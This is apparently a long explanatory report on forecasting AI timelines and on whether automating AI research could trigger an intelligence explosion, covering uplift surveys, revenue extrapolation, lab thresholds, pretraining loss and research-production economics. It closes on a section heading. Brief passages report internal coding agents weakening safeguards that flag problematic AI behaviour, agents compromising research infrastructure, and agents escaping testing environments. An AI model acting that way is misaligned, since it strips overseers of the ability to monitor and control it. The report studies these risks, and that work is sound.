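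The highest estimates come from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in about seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold and doubled roughly every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Staff may well exaggerate, but if they report twice the true gain in both surveys, the doubling time stays the same and only the starting level is wrong. The comparison is still shaky because it has only two points, and the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users while the second is a geometric mean.

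In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimated how much AI had raised researchers' output, using data on code instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that their total output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code for the same result. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI.

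Kwa's figure covers all of a researcher's work. Coding speed is much harder to estimate from the same eightfold rise, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how its researchers now divide their day. If they spend nearly all of it coding, each hour of coding would be about four times as productive as before, but if they spend only 17% of it coding, each hour would be 23 times as productive. The higher figure would already exceed Kokotajlo's target for an AC, even though Anthropic plainly hasn't replaced its engineers.

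A reader of the August update raised a similar worry, asking how any speedup could show that AI can work without programmers. AI Futures Project replied that it expected a continuous transition in which AI does more and more of the coding until it does all of it, with uplift measuring how close it is to that point. This is plausible if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones. But if AI did 95% of the coding instantly and couldn't do the other 5%, engineers would be 20 times as fast and the company would still need them.

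### Revenue and the agreement between methods

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and assumed that revenue would multiply by five to seven each year. They then guessed the leading company's annualized revenue when it first had an AC. Doubling that guess would delay the date by only four or five months.

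In December they had tried a cruder version that extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. They gave this some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but less closely tied to coding. A company can earn more by buying more chips, raising its margins or finding new customers for the same model. Competition can also hold prices down while models improve. The group acknowledged most of these problems and tried to allow for them when choosing its numbers.

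All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for an AC, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing what they implied. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the uncertain numbers for each method and all three depend on the same projections of computing power and research progress. The group also acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before he chose his own values. As a further check, Kokotajlo compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of its pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027.

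The group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 implies an AC by then, because such an AI also does the coding. That is at least two and a half years earlier than Lifland's April median.

### Remote work outside software

None of the three methods measures whether AI can do remote work outside software. METR's time horizons come mainly from software tasks, and coding uplift is measured among software engineers. Revenue is broader, since law firms and call centres also pay for AI, but it doesn't show whether customers are replacing employees or assisting them. Much of it comes from coding. Claude Code's revenue alone reached $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, nine months after its release.

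The dates for TED-AI don't fill this gap, because the model estimates them from research ability, not from any test of payroll or customer service work. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo's August median for TED-AI, November 2028, was a month earlier than his median for an AI that could do all AI research, which seems to reverse the order of the milestones.

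## Using AI workers inside AI companies first

A company that builds an AI that is excellent at AI research could use it immediately, even if it is too mediocre at tasks like payroll to satisfy most employers. Slow adoption elsewhere might therefore hardly delay takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. For example, a hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system. If AI companies use those years to speed up their own research, the hospital will end up adopting a far more capable system than the one it first considered.

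### The company as its own first customer

An AI company can skip most of what a bank has to do to use an AI agent, such as buying it, connecting it to decades-old software, satisfying regulators and persuading staff. The AI company's engineers know how the model tends to fail, and most of their work is already in code, documents and chat messages that the model can read. AI research doesn't require a licence. The company also benefits directly, because it can use an algorithm that its agents discover in March to train a model in April.

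Aschenbrenner argues that automating AI research alone is enough, because the resulting systems could then solve the remaining problems, including robotics. This is his reply to people who expect robotics or slow-moving industries to hold AI back. As evidence that automating AI research is within reach, he points out that some of the field's major advances look simple in hindsight. One was to add a layer's input to its output, so that it computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). Such ideas look easy partly because people forget the simple ideas that failed. A large automated workforce could test thousands of simple ideas if it had enough chips.

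In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also holds back its best models. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, officially because the model is dangerous, but also because it wants to focus on its own research. The public therefore judges AI by weaker products. Something similar may already be happening. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that AI companies have stronger models than they sell, and that the recent acceleration is visible only when those models are counted.

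Customers still matter in this argument, since their payments help buy the chips. If adoption were so slow that revenue stalled, research would slow too. But AI companies need far less adoption to fund their research than transforming the economy would require. By Stewart's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together were already earning about $105 billion a year in October 2026.

### What internal use still requires

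AI agents can do AI research only if they can do it through a computer. Epoch AI lists 60 tasks in AI research, grouped into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Almost all of these tasks can be done remotely, except some hardware work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used the list to classify what its researchers' coding agents produced. In January most of it was code. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Output volume probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a plan is much shorter than a program, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities.

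Agents also use chips that could serve paying customers. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson found about the same rate of growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI over 250 working days. The chips cost OpenAI less than that to run, but if it could have sold the capacity, the list price is roughly the revenue it gave up.

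Researchers seem to find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said that, in a hypothetical trade, they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents for three months.

The company also has to be able to trust the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. It illustrates the likely burden of checking with OpenAI's October release of a large set of AI-generated mathematics. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. AI research is often harder to check than mathematics, because a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out takes an expensive training run.

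OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. This kind of failure is more worrying than a bad idea because an agent working on the monitoring system can make it harder to notice what all the other agents are doing. A bookkeeping agent's mistakes, by comparison, can damage one firm's accounts.

Security is the remaining requirement, because agents that do research need access to a company's most valuable secrets and systems. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the AI model Agent-2. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents themselves had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

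In August OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restrictions therefore slowed work on the best model but left few chips idle.

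Using a model only inside the company doesn't prevent regulators from intervening either. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. The companies' leaders have also called for slower AI development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports such a call from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a similar one that Amodei made on September 12.

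### The entry-level, remote-only researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what its models can do. The October 2024 version included a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

In March 2025 Anthropic began treating the automation of entry-level researchers and a dramatic acceleration of progress as separate levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered automation and required stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The higher level, AI R&D-5, covered acceleration, defined as making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

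The lower threshold soon became hard to test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote in the system card that most of its automated tests for this ability had become too easy for the model. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that three months of better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

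Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold based on the speed of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Neither condition requires an AI that can replace a researcher, so an AI that helps every scientist a great deal could meet the threshold even if it can't do anyone's whole job. Replacing a handful of junior staff might not be enough to meet it.

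How close Anthropic is to the threshold is disputed. Its public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

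By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set itself two goals for automating research. The first was an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September that it had met this goal. The second is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would still work under human supervision, so it could fall well short of the superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027*, which does a researcher's whole job.

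The words "under human direction" matter because, between January and July, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated how often agents finished without intervention.

| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Period | Finished unaided |
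|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

The task lengths are estimates too, and the sample includes only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. They may also have begun delegating more ambitious tasks, which would hide some of the models' improvement. OpenAI warns that the change doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of changes in what researchers delegate.

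These figures imply a much shorter time horizon than software benchmarks do. An agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below the years to decades that Greenblatt expected for easily checked software tasks. OpenAI's researchers presumably hand over many tasks with vaguer goals and messier surroundings. An agent with an independent 46% chance of success on each task of this length would complete five in a row unaided only about 2% of the time. A researcher who steps in when something goes wrong can still save a lot of time, so these failures are a much bigger obstacle to replacing researchers than to helping them.

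The gap between 79% and 25% could also slow overall progress. OpenAI notes that as agents take over some tasks, the least automatable ones will take up more of researchers' time. Suppose monitoring takes half of a project's time and writing serving code takes the other half. Even if agents made the monitoring instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast until they got better at writing the code.

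Until June, the agents' total running time was below the hours worked by OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August it was 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and in October it averaged 5.7 a day per researcher. Running time includes failed attempts, so it doesn't measure useful work. Attendance at office hours is better evidence of usefulness. Several teams held these sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers apparently took those problems to agents instead, which suggests that the agents solved enough of them to be worth asking first.

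Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Weighted by human working time, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, which assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first 26%.

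### Is AI progress getting faster?

Research teams can automate many tasks without improving their models any faster, so METR looked for a change in the models themselves. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. The twofold speedup that Lifland and colleagues compared with *AI 2027* comes from this assessment and applies only to well-specified tasks.

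The public part of the evidence is a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that includes Anthropic's internal models. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

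METR's judgement that AI caused most of this acceleration is much harder to check. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work. METR also thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Still, METR's researchers saw the redacted material and had no evident reason to favour AI as the main explanation. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

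Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries get used up sooner.

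Kwa's code-based estimate for Anthropic earlier in the year was only about 2.5. In the same simple model, this would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6, which isn't enough to double overall progress. Perhaps AI became much more helpful over the summer, researchers depend less on experiments than Cotra assumes, or something other than AI explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

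By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be right if each improvement takes more effort than the last, because AI might then be keeping progress steady without speeding it up.

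### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on opinions or benchmark questions. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers often express this as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A perplexity of two means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

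*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

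Automated research might produce this pattern if it had started to work, but the timing fits poorly. The median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, and the model that began the steep decline must have drawn on earlier research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. Once pretraining worked again, the company could also use chips it had accumulated in the meantime.

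AI may have contributed more to the later models. When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The same steep line could therefore begin with a backlog of human ideas and continue with help from agents.

A seven-times-faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

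Broader capability indexes don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from a December METR research note, which offers the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A dated record of the improvements that went into each model, including whether a person or an agent proposed them, would be better evidence of automated research than the slope of the loss curve.

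## Whether millions of AI researchers would speed up research

Aschenbrenner wrote that millions of automated researchers could plausibly compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this claim. The number of researchers isn't enough to confirm the claim, because a thousand times as many researchers won't get a thousand times as much done if they all have to wait for the same chips.

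### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (slow share + fast share ÷ speed-up of the fast share)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI cannot shorten 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times. If it does that work a thousand times as fast, the speed-up is 9.9 times. However fast AI works, the project still takes at least 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed ten times.

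At an AI company, the slow part may be a training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But the slow share can shrink. If AI learns to do half of the remaining 10 days' work, the limit on the speedup rises from tenfold to twentyfold. Davidson and colleagues found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. It is hard to say whether it will, because nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, as Chan and colleagues point out.

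### The research equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software it becomes:

improvement per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (software level)^(1 − β)

The software level measures how much a company can do with a given chip. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The other exponent, β, is above zero if ideas get harder to find, which they call "fishing out".

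Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. But new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ ÷ β is above 1. Davidson defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows, however large the workforce was at the start.

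Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

Chips are the most obvious other bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill also considered the case in which compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If the supply of chips stays fixed, only a third of the return remains, which would lower r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. In OpenAI's staff survey, losing 30% of a team's compute was about as harmful as losing 40% of its staff. This implies a slightly lower weight for compute, about 0.59 in the same formula, which would still leave r below 1.

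### A thousand times the labour on the same chips

The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. The usual formula is:

research effort = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

In a simple example, compute and labour both start at 1 with equal weight (α = 0.5), then labour rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or just under 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to the square root of compute times labour, so effort rises to √1,000, or about 32.

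| Elasticity | ρ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |

These figures leave out duplicated work. With a λ of 0.7, for example, the 32-fold rise in effort would make progress only 11 times as fast.

An elasticity of 0.5 rules out a software-only intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, unless ideas get easier to find. Research effort can at most double, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. At an elasticity of 1, research effort can grow without limit, but labour has a weight of only one half, so r would have to exceed 2 for growth to keep accelerating. With r at 1.5, a company would get a large jump in speed followed by a gradual slowdown, though progress could still be unusually fast for a few years.

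Epoch AI researchers have used an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, disputes the comparison with AI research. Such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and they cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. He also finds the implied ceilings too low, since he thinks unlimited superhuman researchers would probably speed up progress at least tenfold. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

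### Compute or experiments?

His more important objection is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is, and an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the same effect in arguing that an explosion could happen without new hardware.

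This works only if small experiments are informative enough. Josephson identifies this as a crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, because some improvements may show up only in large models. If so, research is limited by the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the largest models, and better algorithms don't increase that number when the largest models grow as well.

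Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If much of the measured progress depended on growing models, progress would slow once compute stopped growing.

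Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and research compute changed with their relative prices. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero, which would mean labour can't replace experiments at all.

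They can't tell from their data which version is right. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and the research compute figures come from multiplying every company's training compute by a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They lean slightly towards the version with near-frontier experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues use a method that doesn't require the elasticity. They ask how much more productive a company's research becomes when its best model gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity after a gain of 16 points, or about 9% a point, which is probably an overestimate. At 15% a point, 16 points would make research more than nine times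 as productive. However, the gain per point appears to be rising, so the threshold could be close.

### How many researchers can work at once

Most of these models assume that a company can keep adding researchers and always get some proportional benefit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

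He therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing research among workers and combining their results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example. The effective amount of research is the smaller of two quantities, the raw inputs and the amount that this technology lets a company use at once. After full automation, the outcome depends on how fast that limit rises:

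- If it rises at least as fast as the research inputs, the usual model holds, and progress explodes if the returns are high enough.
- If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology that the researchers are improving, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

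Historical estimates of r can't distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks companies usually ran short of researchers before they ran out of ways to use them, so the limit would hardly show in past data.

The speedup from adding researchers is limited partly because many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. A million researchers also need a million useful and different things to do. AI copies have an advantage over human researchers here, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without onboarding. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain.

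Being identical is also a weakness. If 100 researchers think independently and each has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw in a popular method, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If all 100 think exactly alike, the chance remains 1%. Trammell suggests that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make copies more diverse eventually, since they can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain.

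Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving progressively larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Each group would have the same amount of time, because if larger groups worked for longer, a slowdown could mean that the easy improvements had run out, not that the agents were duplicating work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they can raise the limit.

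*GitSwarm* (2026) describes a similar setup in which agents worked on three research problems and kept their results in a shared repository. Their results improved, but this alone doesn't show how much the agents gained from one another's discoveries.

Ord examines how long each round of self-improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, only five fit into those four years. From then on, speed would grow sixteenfold a year. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time but still allows a very fast takeoff.

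### What if today's companies are the slow ones?

People who doubt that more labour would help research much seldom consider what would happen with less labour. Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three imaginary companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
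| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | similar to today's leading companies | the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AIs that run 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of its year. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

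The two steps need not have equal effects. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandth of the labour would make research about 500 times slower, but a thousand times the labour would make it only twice as fast. Greenblatt considers a similar case, in which a wheat field yields far less with a hundredth of its water but little more with a hundred times as much. He doubts that AI research happens to be at a point like this today, because its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. A commenter objected that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown over that time. Someone who accepts this objection can agree that SlowCorp would do badly and still expect little speedup from AutomatedCorp.

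### Choosing better experiments

Very fast takeoffs in the AI Futures Project's model usually depend on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Better taste lets a company get more from the same chips. Suppose those chips allow 100 experiments a month and one in 20 leads to a useful improvement. The company gets five improvements a month, and hiring a thousand more people who choose no better doesn't change that. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in five, it gets 20. Trammell accepts that smarter researchers could speed up progress even if a company can't use more researchers.

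Some evidence suggests that AI is acquiring this judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But choosing a good next step is easier than directing a research programme, and OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgement in the autumn.

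In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains how the scenario deals with limited compute. Sceptics argue that only AIs already smarter than human researchers could use chips much more efficiently, so an intelligence explosion could not begin until after AGI. The *AI 2027* team replied that many smaller gains are available earlier, such as letting the same researchers think faster. When the team asked AI researchers how much a large AI workforce would help if compute stayed the same, most expected research to go somewhat faster. Alexander argues that these gains compound into a takeoff of about a year. The researchers' answers give modest support to that conclusion, which also requires each gain to speed up the next.

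In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a more specific scenario, in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times the labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports guesses that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. In the formula above, with equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a factor of 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and a factor of 20 at about 0.93. The comparison is rough because that formula keeps compute fixed and treats faster workers as more workers.

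Most of the five said the main constraint was the time and compute that experiments need. They thought AI could still get more from each experiment by avoiding subtle mistakes and stopping unpromising runs early. They disagreed about how much better it could get at choosing experiments. One thought that many people are already good at this and that noisy results limit how good anyone can be. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices could help a great deal. The sample is small, and the five, who all came from Forethought's professional network, were probably inclined to expect fast progress.

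Davidson is also far from certain. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They give only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years, which would be close to Aschenbrenner's claim, though they count progress from both software and compute.

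### When the number of workers matters

The elasticity also determines how much a better estimate of the number of AI workers would improve a forecast. Estimates of how many AI workers the same chips can run differ by a factor of up to a few thousand. At an elasticity of 0.5, if a company already had 1,000 times today's research labour, another thousandfold increase would speed up its research by about 0.1%. At an elasticity of 1, the same increase would make its research 32 times faster, so a thousandfold error in the number of workers would ruin the forecast.

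The number of remote workers measures the available labour, but the dispute over AI research is mostly about judgement, how long successive steps take, and how many useful experiments the chips allow. Two companies with a million AI researchers each could progress at very different speeds if they differed in any of these.

AI companies could find out more without automating anything further. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could also randomly assign its teams different amounts of AI labour and compute and compare the results, though some teams would have to work with fewer chips.

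## Models with no arrival day: automation as a rising share of tasks

Forecasters try to date the arrival of a single system, such as a drop-in remote worker or an automated researcher. Economists usually describe automation as the share of tasks that machines have taken over, and that share can rise for years before any machine replaces a whole employee. Davidson built a model of AI takeoff on this idea in 2023, and Epoch AI published another in March 2025. The AI in these models doesn't have to be one general worker, and Davidson thinks his model fits better with many narrow AIs working together.

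### From 20% of tasks to all of them

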